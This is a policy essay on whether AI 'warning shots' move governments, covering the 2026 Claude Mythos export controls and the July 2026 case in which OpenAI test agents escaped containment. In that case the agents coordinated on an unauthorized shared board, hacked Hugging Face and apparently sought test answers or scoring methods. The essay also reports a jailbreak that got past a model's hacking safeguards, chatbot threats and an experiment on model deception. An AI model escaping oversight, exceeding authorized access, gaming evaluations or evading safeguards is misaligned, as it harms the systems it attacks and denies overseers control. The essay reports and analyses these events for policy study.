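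Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), used these results in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). He argued that the students were mainly afraid of looking foolish. A fire alarm removes this fear because everyone hears it and knows that everyone else does too. Evidence of dangerous AI would be more like the smoke, because people could always argue about what it meant.

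He did not expect experts to settle the argument, because they often misjudge their own field. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90 percent sure that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he produced one. MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) quotes the essay's conclusion that people who fail to act without an alarm will wait "until it's too late to help much, in the best case".

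Yudkowsky was thinking mainly of AI researchers, and his argument may fit heads of government less well. Neither Xi nor Trump has to wait for colleagues to move first, though their subordinates do, like the students, especially in China. If either leader publicly called AI an emergency, his statement would work much like a fire alarm, because everyone below him would know that it was safe to agree.

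The pseudonymous essayist Gwern raised a different objection in 2024. In *What Is an ‘AI Warning Shot’?*, he wrote that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". Because nothing terrible happens in a near miss, people can disagree about whether it proves that the danger is real or exaggerated. His example is Sydney, the persona of a Microsoft chatbot that threatened its users in early 2023. People found the threats funny, as they might a small child's death threats, because the chatbot could not carry them out. Microsoft patched the chatbot, people made songs and jokes about it, and similar behavior in later models surprised hardly anyone.

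Accident investigators call this the normalization of deviance. When people see a fault and nothing bad follows, they come to regard it as normal. Gwern's argument is convincing for near misses, and the one at the Davis-Besse reactor fits it well. But people sometimes learn from a near miss, as the White House did from the American laboratory mistakes of 2014. The argument is also much weaker for an accident with victims, because nobody can claim that the fault was harmless.

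The founder of PauseAI US, which campaigns to halt frontier AI development, expects confusion even after a real disaster. She imagines an AI that controls intensive-care equipment and kills several thousand patients because it calculates that this would reduce suffering and costs. The news would come from one hospital at a time. Reporters might first blame a power cut, then a faulty software update, then sabotage. By the time investigators found the cause, much of the public would have lost interest or settled on another explanation. A second such disaster would seem less shocking.

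She also thinks experts have already wasted several opportunities. She recalls that everyone in AI safety once agreed that they would have to stop if a model deceived its developers about its goals. When researchers at Anthropic reported an experiment in which a model did something similar, specialists argued about whether it counted, and the public got used to chatbots that lie. She surely exaggerates how united the specialists had been, but a government would have found it hard to act while they disagreed. She proposes teaching people, before an accident happens, what it would mean and what they should demand.

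Too many warnings can also do harm. People may get used to a danger that is still growing (habituation), or stop believing those who warn them because earlier warnings seemed exaggerated (crying wolf). *Preparing for a Warning Shot* notes that researchers who think the risk is very high have a motive to make ambiguous results sound alarming, and that critics say some have already done so. Even a documented attack can raise this suspicion, as when LeCun accused Anthropic of scaring people for commercial gain.

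People could draw the wrong lesson from a disaster even if everyone blamed it on AI. *Will there be warning shots?*, a page on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares, argues that an AI capable of killing everyone would not make clumsy mistakes first, so the early disasters would come from weaker systems. If a terrorist used such a system to make a biological weapon, AI companies could say the real danger was AI in the wrong hands, and ask for permission to build a better defence as fast as possible.

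In early 2021, Soares told fellow campaigners that if they could not get risky virus research banned after COVID-19, they had no chance with AI. He reasoned that AI companies have far more money at stake than virus researchers. By October 2022, he thought the campaigners had achieved "approximately nothing". One reader noted that $30 billion for pandemic preparedness had been dropped from President Biden's spending plans.

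Other readers thought Soares was generalizing too much from one case. They pointed out that governments had dealt fairly well with the Y2K computer bug and had set up a system to track dangerous asteroids. Trump's 2025 pause in funding for the most dangerous virus experiments also suggests that Soares gave up on governments too early. But the pause came five years after the pandemic began, and a delay that long would be much more serious with a technology that improves every few months.

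### AI as a threat to rulers

In *Warning Shots: A Theory*, written after the AI break-ins of July 2026, the AI researcher David Krueger argues that a single AI incident could kill everyone, including the people in power, and that a smaller disaster might not come first. Politicians could usually wait for a disaster before acting because their own lives were not at stake, but he thinks AI is different. He argues that leaders who understood the danger would treat AI as seriously as a possible war. He compares AI to nuclear weapons, whose power governments understood before anyone had set one off.

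The comparison with the bomb only partly supports the case for restraint. The American leaders who understood the bomb's power raced to build it. Krueger acknowledges that after 1945 both superpowers said they wanted disarmament but could not agree on the terms, and they built thousands of warheads. Leaders took the weapons seriously because they feared for their own survival, but they did not give them up.

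It may be easier to persuade leaders that AI threatens their hold on power than that it could cause extinction. A Chinese leader who dismisses talk of extinction could still fear a system that the party cannot control. Krueger also thinks governments may not need a catastrophe to act. Lost jobs could turn voters against AI, and less harmful incidents could make politicians pay attention.

### Why a race might continue anyway

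Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, makes the most pessimistic prediction: two governments could both understand the danger perfectly and race anyway. The paper, which first appeared in December 2025, is a mathematical model of two countries competing to deploy artificial general intelligence. The country that deploys first is the leader, and the other is the follower. Their expected payoffs are:

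- Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

V is the value of the technology, and S is the share of it that goes to the follower. The technology is safe with probability π; otherwise there is a disaster and each country loses D. The leader also pays I to deploy the technology.

A country prefers to lead if the leader's payoff is higher than the follower's. The difference between the two is (1 − 2S)πV − I. The size of the disaster, D, does not appear in it and so does not affect the choice, because both countries suffer the disaster whoever causes it. Nuclear deterrence works differently. A country that does not attack can expect to survive, so a more destructive war gives both sides a stronger reason to wait.

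To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that winning is worth 100, losing is worth nothing, and a country that races has a 0.5 chance of winning and a 0.1 chance of bringing about disaster. This example leaves out the cost of deployment. It also separates the chance of winning from the chance of avoiding disaster, whereas Tan uses one probability for both.

| If the country waits, the chance of disaster is | Value of racing | Value of waiting | Advantage of racing |
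|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, the same as if it races | 50 − 0.1D | −0.1D | 50 |
| 0.05, because its restraint makes everyone safer | 50 − 0.1D | −0.05D | 50 − 0.05D |
| 0.15, because its rival is more careless | 50 − 0.1D | −0.15D | 50 + 0.05D |

In the first row, racing is better than waiting by 50, however bad the disaster would be. If D is 600, a country that races can expect to lose 10, while one that waits can expect to lose 60. Tan calls this the "suicide region", where each government expects racing to leave it worse off than if nobody deployed the technology, but races because it expects waiting to be even worse.

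In the second row, by contrast, racing loses its advantage when D reaches 1,000, and waiting is better at any higher value. The worse the disaster, the less waiting needs to reduce the chance of it. If D is 10,000, a government should wait even if this lowers the chance of disaster by only slightly more than half a percentage point. A scare can therefore produce restraint in this model, but only if a government believes that its own restraint lowers the risk.

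In the third row, a scare makes the race worse. A government that thinks its rival is careless has an extra reason to win, which gets stronger as the disaster gets bigger. Tan calls this the "saviour premium". American officials who distrust Chinese safety standards might reason this way, and so might Chinese officials who distrust American companies.

Tan predicts that a warning shot will not slow the race by itself, but the prediction relies on strong assumptions. One is that the country that deploys second gets almost nothing. If the two countries shared the benefits equally, the pressure to deploy first would vanish, and DeepSeek's success suggests that a close second place has been valuable in practice. Another assumption is that restraint does not reduce the danger. Tan assumes that AI becomes safer with more research time, but compares leading and following at the same moment, so the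 comparison leaves out the extra time a country might gain by waiting.

The model also treats the rival's decision to race as fixed. Tan contrasts it with a RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in which the two countries decide beforehand whether to race. If the harm from a disaster would outweigh the benefit of winning, mutual restraint can be stable, because neither side gains by breaking it. A scare might therefore do more good while both governments are still deciding than it would later.

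Tan offers some evidence, noting that the United States and China sped up in 2024 and 2025 while experts warned of extinction. That fits the model, but governments that did not believe the warnings would have sped up too.

Even in Tan's model, a scare could help indirectly by leading governments to change the payoffs, either by making whoever deploys an uncertified system forfeit a large deposit or by agreeing to share the winner's gains. To remove the problem, the deposit would have to be twice each country's losses from the disaster, which Tan admits nobody could pay. Inspections could reassure both sides while the technology was still far off, but near the end of the race, one side might learn from them that it was about to lose and respond by deploying an unsafe system first.

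### Predictions to test

Some of these predictions conflict, so the events of 2026 could not bear out all of them.

- After a public failure that people clearly blame on AI, at least one government will adopt a binding rule or a costly restraint that had looked politically impossible.
- Officials will mostly choose measures that somebody had drafted before the incident.
- After a cyberattack or another misuse of AI, governments will put more effort into using AI for defence than into limiting it.
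- Near misses, and incidents whose cause is in dispute, will lead to statements but rarely to binding rules.
- Each new incident of a familiar kind will get a weaker response unless it does much more harm than the last.
- Leaders will react more strongly to AI that threatens their own control, for example inside government or military networks, than to similar damage at a private company.
- A scare will slow a government down only if its leaders believe that their own restraint makes disaster less likely. If they think their rival is more careless, they will speed up.

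## Claude Mythos: a scare without an accident, April–June 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it said was too good at hacking to sell to the public. The model had not harmed anyone. Yet by the middle of June the Trump administration, which had promised to leave AI companies alone, had forced Anthropic to withdraw two newer models of the same family. Most theories of warning shots would predict a weaker reaction to a demonstration without victims. Chinese officials were alarmed too, mainly because an American company had the model and they did not.

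### What the model could do

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organizations, so that they could fix their software before attackers had a similar model. It named the program Project Glasswing and promised up to $100 million in usage credits (Quartz, 2026). Anthropic said the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary*). By June about 200 firms had access, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*).

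Independent tests mattered because a company has a reason to exaggerate what its product can do. The British government's AI Security Institute reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that Mythos succeeded 73 percent of the time on expert-level hacking problems, which no model could solve before April 2025. Mythos was also the first model to finish a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which the institute thinks would take a person about 20 hours. It finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

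Nobody was defending the simulated network, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The institute therefore concluded only that Mythos could attack small, poorly defended networks once someone had given it access. The model got stuck in a second simulation, of an industrial control system, but a later version completed that one too, again in 3 of 10 attempts, according to The Decoder.

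Skeptics pointed out that OpenAI had released GPT-5.5, which scored about as well as Mythos on several hacking tests, without causing a disaster. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found that some skeptics were comparing GPT-5.5 with an early, weaker version of Mythos. It estimated that the version Anthropic gave to companies was about seven months ahead of the trend (range 3 to 13 months) in writing exploits, the code that uses a software flaw to break into a system.

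Epoch was less sure that Mythos was much better than older models at finding flaws. Reports of serious flaws at 21 large organizations were 142 percent above their 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. But the Glasswing partners were also spending far more on searching for them, and older models might have found many of the same flaws. In curl, which is widely used and heavily checked software, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

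The danger was therefore real, but the public evidence for it came from simulations and repaired bugs. Mythos was not a focusing event in Birkland's sense.

### From a hands-off policy to an export ban

The American government's response went up and down the levels of response within about six weeks.

| Date, 2026 | American step | Level of response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Trump calls off the signing of an order on testing frontier models | None |
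| 2 June | Trump signs a version with a shorter testing period | New institutions, voluntary for companies |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department bars foreigners from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Costly restraint |
| 26 June | The department lets some American organizations use Mythos 5 again; OpenAI limits access to GPT-5.6 at the government's request | Costly restraint, eased for one company and extended to another |
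| 30 June | The department lifts the controls | End of restraint on Anthropic, with conditions |
| 9 July | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 broadly | End of restraint on OpenAI |

Industry pressure stopped the first attempt at a policy. In May the White House had invited AI executives to the Oval Office to watch Trump sign an executive order on AI. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, lobbied against it overnight. Sacks reportedly dismissed the draft as "just something doomers wanted". Trump cancelled the ceremony, saying he did not want a regulatory "blocker" to America's lead over China.

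The order he signed on 2 June was nearly identical, but it cut the time companies could give the government to examine a model from 90 days to 30. Much of the order dealt with defence. It required agencies to protect federal networks and the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse where companies and the government could share and repair software flaws. This fits the prediction that a hacking scare would mostly strengthen defences.

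The order also gave the director of the National Security Agency, which does both electronic spying and cyber defence, the power to decide which AI models were powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". The director would base this decision on classified tests of the models' hacking ability. The Commerce Department's testing centre was left with a minor role. In Baumgartner and Jones's terms, a new set of officials had taken over part of the issue, but they specialised in espionage and cyberwarfare rather than in loss of control.

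On 9 June Anthropic released Mythos 5 to trusted partners and Fable 5 to the public. They were the same underlying model, but Fable had much stronger safeguards against hacking. Three days later, the US government sent the company an export control directive. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the directive barred all foreign nationals from both models, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it took both models offline for everyone.

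A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The department seems to have used its power to require export licences. GigaLaw's *Commerce Department Lifts Restrictions on Anthropic's AI Models*, citing the New York Times, reports that the later letter lifting the order removed the licence requirement for exports and in-country transfers of the models. Washington had mostly used this power on AI chips, and the law firm Greenberg Traurig describes the June order as the first known use of its kind.

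### Amazon's report and Anthropic's reply

The letter gave no details of the government's concern, but Anthropic learned more over the next two weeks. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to get Fable to identify several software flaws that its safeguards should have stopped it from discussing. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

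Anthropic says that weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tried, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, could write the same code. If that is true, foreigners barred from using Fable could still have got from other models whatever this trick would have given them. But Anthropic had good reason to play the problem down. Officials may also have worried less about this trick than about the next one, since a bypass that removed all of Fable's safeguards would have given the public something close to Mythos.

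Anthropic responded with a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also blocks more harmless programming requests. The filter is the main technical change either side has described, and it probably did little for public safety if other models could already do the same work. Anthropic reports that the Commerce Department's testers considered both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong, which suggests that the government had learned more about the model rather than that the model had become much safer.

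Anthropic also promised to give officials earlier access to important models, tell them about serious jailbreaks, and set aside staff and computing power for joint research. DW, citing a letter seen by Reuters, reports that Commerce Secretary Lutnick lifted the controls after the company agreed to detect and address security risks. The controls had lasted 18 days. According to Noqta (2026), a technology site, Lutnick warned that they could return if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

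### Dean Ball and the "involuntary licensing regime"

Officially, the United States still had no licensing system for AI. The White House order states that its testing section does not authorize any mandatory licence or permit for releasing a model. Dean Ball, who helped write Trump's 2025 AI Action Plan, argued in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) that the government had nevertheless created a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime".

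Ball had made this argument when Trump signed the order, and he thought two later events proved him right. First the government ended public access to Fable. Then OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of companies at the government's request. OpenAI was free to refuse, but it had just seen what could happen to a competitor. Ball also complained that companies could not find out how to get approval, because the administration itself did not know which safety standards would satisfy it.

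Ball had seen signs of this before June. According to *Dean Ball on Claude Mythos*, a blog post by the software company MindStudio, the White House had reportedly stopped Anthropic from giving more organizations access to Mythos, and Ball called this intervention an "informal, highly improvised licensing regime".

The administration described its role differently. When OpenAI wanted to release GPT-5.6, a White House official insisted that "no such permission is required or granted", according to Hogue-Spears in *China's "Mythos moment" is coming. Its release gate is already built*. But Lutnick had written on social media that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. His reference to approval seems inconsistent with the official's claim that companies did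 not need permission.

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reaches the same conclusion as Ball from the political left, and calls the export ban a stark contradiction of the June order. That may overstate the legal conflict. The order says only that its testing section creates no licensing power, and a later clause preserves departments' existing authority under other laws. The Commerce Department could therefore use its export powers without breaking the order, although companies that had read "voluntary" as a promise were bound to feel misled.

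"Licensing" fairly describes the effect on two companies, but in June 2026 the government could stop a release without giving the company a standard to meet or a way to appeal, as a normal licensing system would. Officials reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. According to SmarterX, Ball proposed that government-certified auditors check each company against its own safety framework, instead of having officials clear one model at a time.

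The ban may also have been meant to punish Anthropic. The Defense Department had declared the company a supply-chain risk in March, after it insisted on limits to military use of its models. The Center for American Progress accepts that the export controls may have been legitimate, but thinks the administration's record of punishing its opponents makes it hard to trust. However, a feud with Anthropic alone would have given officials little reason to slow down OpenAI, so the restrictions on GPT-5.6 are some of the best evidence that at least part of the government was worried about what these models could do.

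### Beijing's fear of an American weapon

On 15 April, eight days after Anthropic announced Mythos, China's most senior intelligence official warned about AI, but he was concerned about a different danger. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, was writing in *Qiushi*, the party's leading theoretical journal. Trivium China's *China’s spy chief lays out threat landscape* (2026) summarizes the six kinds of threat he described, which ranged from separatism and terrorism to technological competition between great powers.

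Chen's evidence on AI came from the US-Israeli war with Iran. He wrote that armies had used AI to combine intelligence, recognize targets and support decisions, and that this showed its "tremendous impact" on future warfare and human civilization. Trivium, whose summary does not mention Mythos, read the article as a sign that Beijing felt more urgency about military AI, technological self-reliance and energy supplies. Chen wanted security agencies to warn of threats earlier and respond faster, but he was thinking mainly of threats from other countries. He wrote about AI again in September, after AI agents had broken into real systems.

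Reports of official alarm about Mythos itself came later. The Next Web's *China champions open AI to the world* cites a Bloomberg report, published before Xi's September visit to the United States, that Chinese officials feared the model could become an offensive cyber weapon and resented Anthropic's refusal to let China use it even for ordinary purposes. Without access, most Chinese software companies had to wait for something as good, while Glasswing partners could use Mythos to find flaws in their own products.

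Xiao Qian, a policy scholar at Tsinghua University, thinks Washington has moved from worrying about AI's safety to worrying about who controls it, and that "security narratives" could become tools for keeping others out. Xiao (2026), in *US-China AI race must strike a balance between security and openness*, was writing about distillation, the practice of training a cheaper model on a better model's answers, and did not discuss Mythos. But the article appeared two weeks after Anthropic restricted Mythos, and the argument applies easily to that case. Xiao also thinks the rivalry makes talks on military AI and the security of infrastructure more urgent.

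Much of the Chinese alarm about Mythos was probably fear of its owner, since it would likely have faded, along with the resentment, if Anthropic had sold the model to Beijing. Someone afraid of the technology itself would still have worried about criminals using it or the model acting on its own. Chinese officials may well have had such worries too, but the reports contain little sign of them.

American officials had both fears. The June order applied only to foreigners, so under its terms an American criminal could have kept using Fable. But export controls are designed to reach foreigners, and the department may have chosen them because they were available. The limits on GPT-5.6 also kept most Americans from using it, which makes more sense if officials feared the capability whoever had it. Singapore, which was not competing to build such a model, took a more practical approach, with its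 cybersecurity agency telling operators of essential services to review their defences.

Beijing hardly got beyond statements on the scale of responses. Chen's article is one such statement, though it cannot be shown that Mythos prompted it. Officials were also considering sanctions on American AI companies if Washington acted first, but those would have been retaliation rather than restraint. In July the Commerce Ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss restricting foreign access to their best models, according to Hogue-Spears, who sees this as part of a shift towards treating AI as a strategic asset.

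No Chinese company had released a model in the same class as Mythos, so Beijing had nothing comparable to withhold, and its willingness to hold back a dangerous Chinese model remained untested. Comparing the two governments only by how much they gave up would therefore be unfair.

### Did Mythos play the part of the missile crisis?

In early May, Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, pointed to the nuclear treaties that followed the Cuban missile crisis and Chernobyl, and wrote that Mythos "may be starting to play a similar role" for AI (*Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*).

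The main evidence is timing. The two governments had held no official dialogue on AI since the Geneva meeting of May 2024, and the Trump administration had shown little interest in another. On 24 April, 17 days after the Mythos announcement, a Treasury official said that AI would be on the agenda when Trump met Xi in Beijing in May. The Wall Street Journal then reported that the governments were considering regular talks about models that behave unexpectedly, autonomous weapons and attacks by non-state groups. China's foreign ministry said only that it had no information.

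The newsletter also gives good reasons why Mythos might have made Washington more interested in talking to China. If the United States delayed its own models for safety checks, it would want China to do the same so that it kept its lead. Restricting access to Mythos would also achieve little if terrorists could get an equally capable Chinese model. Anthropic's Amodei thought Chinese companies were only six to twelve months behind, which would leave American officials little time to reach an agreement before that could happen.

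But a short lead is also a reason to race, and Trump had given that reason for cancelling the May signing. The newsletter names no official who said that Mythos changed the agenda. The leaders would have met anyway, and their governments had been arguing about AI chips for years.

The comparison with Cuba is weaker still. Both superpowers had nuclear weapons in 1962, but only the United States had a model like Mythos in the spring of 2026. The years from 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had the bomb, are a closer match. Talks on controlling nuclear weapons failed in that period, and the Soviet Union built its own bomb.

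Chinese specialists described in the newsletter had similar doubts about American motives. Some believed the United States asks for shared limits when its lead is small and relies on restrictions when it is large. They also worried about verification. Inspectors who could examine a model's parameters and training data might steal its secrets. But a promise without inspections would be hard to trust, as the negotiators of the nuclear test ban had found. Others doubted that any deal would survive the next change of government in Washington.

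Chernobyl is a better comparison, because the conventions on warning and help that followed it required little of governments, and the incident channel that China and the United States agreed on in September 2026 is a similar kind of measure. But AI agents had broken into real computer systems by then, so it is very hard to say how much Mythos contributed to the agreement.

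## AI agents break into real systems: the American response, July–November 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into the computers of Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and datasets. Several other AI companies soon admitted similar failures. Nobody died, and the victims seem to have lost little. OpenAI and Anthropic nevertheless interrupted their work on new models. The federal government, which had forced two Anthropic models off the market in June, imposed no new limits.

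### The summer break-ins

OpenAI's agents escaped during a test of how well its models could hack, and broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face's investigators recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions between 9 and 13 July, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. The agents spent about two and a half days inside the company's systems. The only customer content they reached was five datasets, all apparently connected with hacking tests. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI realized four days later that its agents were probably responsible.

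METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, published a brief independent investigation on 26 August. It found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared board that nobody had authorized. About 700 of them joined the attack. Hugging Face's investigators believed the agents were looking for the answers to their test, while METR thought they mostly wanted to find out how it was scored.

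On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organizations during tests that the company had set up wrongly, some as early as April. It reported a fourth case in September. Meta and Google also acknowledged breaches. California alleges that OpenAI's models reached non-public data on Australian government websites in June, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). One of the sites was a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system.

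OpenAI did not dispute the cause of the July attack, which it called a "warning shot" in its account of 26 August. *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (Bonk, 2026) quotes the company on agents taking dangerous actions that no human had directed. The number of incidents is less certain. California says OpenAI told state investigators that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly reported only 27 cases. Most of these incidents were probably not successful attacks, and no court has examined California's claim.

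| Actor | Furthest step by early December 2026 | Level of response | Began before OpenAI's July disclosure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Paused most work on its most capable models and shelved a release | Costly restraint | No |
| Anthropic | Paused its riskier training for several weeks | Costly restraint | No |
| President Trump | Voluntary accord and Super Intelligence Force | Statement and new institution | No |
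| Congress | One senator's investigation | None | No |
| Federal Trade Commission | Inquiry into several AI companies | Use of existing law | Yes |
| California's attorney general | Lawsuit against OpenAI | Use of existing law | No |
| State legislatures | Laws in New York, Illinois and California | Binding rules | Mostly |

### The companies stop work

OpenAI paused more of its work as new problems appeared. On 7 August it stopped internal work on its next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, wherever that work did not meet new security controls. On 18 August it announced that it had halted for two weeks the training that prepares its latest models for release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic stopped external tests of its models' hacking ability and paused its riskier training for several weeks.

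On 20 September, after OpenAI had tightened its security, an agent escaped during a training run and contacted an outside chatbot. California alleges that OpenAI detected this within minutes, but that the run continued for another two hours before staff intervened. If so, the company had improved its ability to detect escapes much more than its ability to stop them.

Within days OpenAI said it would pause all other training and testing of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools, until it was confident in additional safeguards. In its report, OpenAI attributed the decision to the 20 September escape, while the Associated Press linked it to earlier incidents in which agents had probed American government websites. OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to the Wall Street Journal, in internal tests the model had not reliably stayed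 within its authorized limits.

OpenAI gave up weeks of training and a product launch while its competitors continued to release models. This restraint delayed its best models by weeks or months, but OpenAI did not give up on more powerful ones. It began to release GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, six days after it ended the August hold, although the public version refuses advanced hacking requests. By early December its subscribers could use GPT-6.2 Astra, which the newsletter writer thezvi, in *AI #197*, called the latest frontier model.

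Some people in the industry wanted a slowdown that applied to everyone. Employees appealed for one in a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. On 12 September Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed three measures: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, an industry agreement on the pace of development, and international cooperation. Anthropic promised to adopt the first measure whatever its competitors did. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match it, and Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right".

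A shared slowdown would hurt each company less than slowing down alone, because none of them would fall behind the others. This may explain why rivals who rarely agree supported the idea so quickly. But Meta's Mark Zuckerberg suggested that the industry did not need a general slowdown, though Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns. By December OpenAI was giving outside evaluators at least some access. Amodei, who evidently did not think promises between companies would be enough, had by then published a second essay with a five-part plan for legislation.

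### Congress and the federal agencies

The most visible reaction in Congress came from Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, who opened an investigation of OpenAI in September. Hawley was suspicious of AI companies before the break-ins. Hindustan Times' *The Silicon Valley Campaign to Win Trump Over on AI Regulation* describes his opposition to attempts in 2025 to override state AI laws. He and Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, considered overriding these laws a giveaway to the technology industry.

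Members of Congress received briefings, but the bills on incident reporting and the FRONTIER bill stalled, even though OpenAI, the company at fault, had itself called for mandatory national rules on 9 September. The bills may have stalled because Congress was passing so little legislation of any kind. CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026) noted that Congress had managed little significant legislation all year and judged quick action unlikely. The same article mentions a meeting in Washington on keeping AI in the service of humans, where the guests included Bannon, the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders and lawmakers from both parties. They agreed on the danger, but this did not lead to a bill that could pass.

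An official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, was investigating AI companies including OpenAI and Anthropic. Axios reported that the inquiry had started before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, so it may not have been a response to the break-ins, despite the timing of the confirmation.

The Justice Department set up its own task force in a memorandum dated 13 October, which it announced on 5 November. According to the law firm Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), its main purpose is to protect American leadership in AI from misuse by foreign governments, criminal organizations, and people or companies that break the law. A company whose agents escape by accident does not fit easily into that list, although prosecutors could decide that it had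 broken the law. The task force will also advise on legislation that promotes innovation "without burdensome regulation". At the task force's request, prosecutors should tell it before they open an AI investigation or bring charges. This could make enforcement more consistent, but it also gives officials in Washington a chance to discourage cases they dislike.

### The states

New York, Illinois and California all had AI laws that took shape or took effect around the time of the break-ins, but most of the work on them had started earlier. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and the governor signed it that December. From January 2027 it will require large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours. Illinois legislators normally finish their regular session by the end of May, and Californian legislators have to introduce most bills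 by February, so their 2026 laws were probably well under way before July too. News of the break-ins may have helped supporters in California win the final votes.

The RAISE Act would not have revealed the July attack any sooner, because OpenAI discovered the break-in only after the victim had announced it. The law would be more useful for the many smaller escapes that California says OpenAI did not make public.

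California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, responded directly to the break-ins. He said in September that his office was examining both OpenAI and Anthropic, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. His office subpoenaed OpenAI in October. On 16 November Bonta sued the company for creating a public nuisance and breaking the state's unfair competition law. He also accused it of stonewalling state investigations, according to Johnson's (2026) *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*.

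In CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, Bonta blames the attack on a company culture that put growth before safety and dismisses "science fiction fantasies" of rogue AI. Blaming the company suits a lawyer, since a court can punish a careless company but not an AI agent. It also lets him act without a new law. OpenAI replied that it took the problem seriously and that he was singling it out for a challenge every major AI laboratory had found.

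The state is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for every violation it proves. If a court counted each of the 80 alleged incidents as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the penalty would be $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI, but a court might count many more violations. The state also wants OpenAI to hand over any profits from misconduct, and it is asking for an injunction. The injunction would matter most because it could let a judge decide how the company tests its models.

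### From "strong and smart" to "I don't mind guardrails"

On 14 September, two days after Amodei's essay, Trump responded on social media to the calls for a slowdown. He wrote that the only control AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He also claimed that a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres was pleasing only China, and that his administration had already stopped Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things. CBS News could not tell which powers over AI companies he meant. The June export controls are one example of such powers, so his claim had some basis.

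Share prices slipped that morning, which gave Trump another reason to reject a slowdown. *Trump dismisses need for guardrails as a 'SICK conspiracy' against AI* (The Korea Times, 2026) attributes the fall to investors' concern that slower AI development would reduce demand for chips and data centres.

On 26 September, a day or so after OpenAI's broadest pause became public, Trump said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes". Three days later he signed the White House accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's xAI. The companies agreed to internal controls, outside audits and board oversight. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that he presented it as a way for the industry to "self-police". Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*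 reports that the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force.

Trump sounded more flexible after the midterm elections of 3 November, in which Republicans lost both chambers of Congress. "I don't mind guardrails," he told CBS's *60 Minutes* in an interview broadcast on 8 November. According to *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026), he was also open to working with Democrats on safeguards, but he did not want rules that put the United States in "a deep second position" behind China.

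The new tone probably had more to do with the election than with the break-ins. Trump had known about the Hugging Face attack since the summer and still dismissed guardrails in September. By the time of his second statement, the election meant that he would soon need Democratic votes to pass any bill. He could express interest in a policy without giving anything up, and he did not name a rule he would accept.

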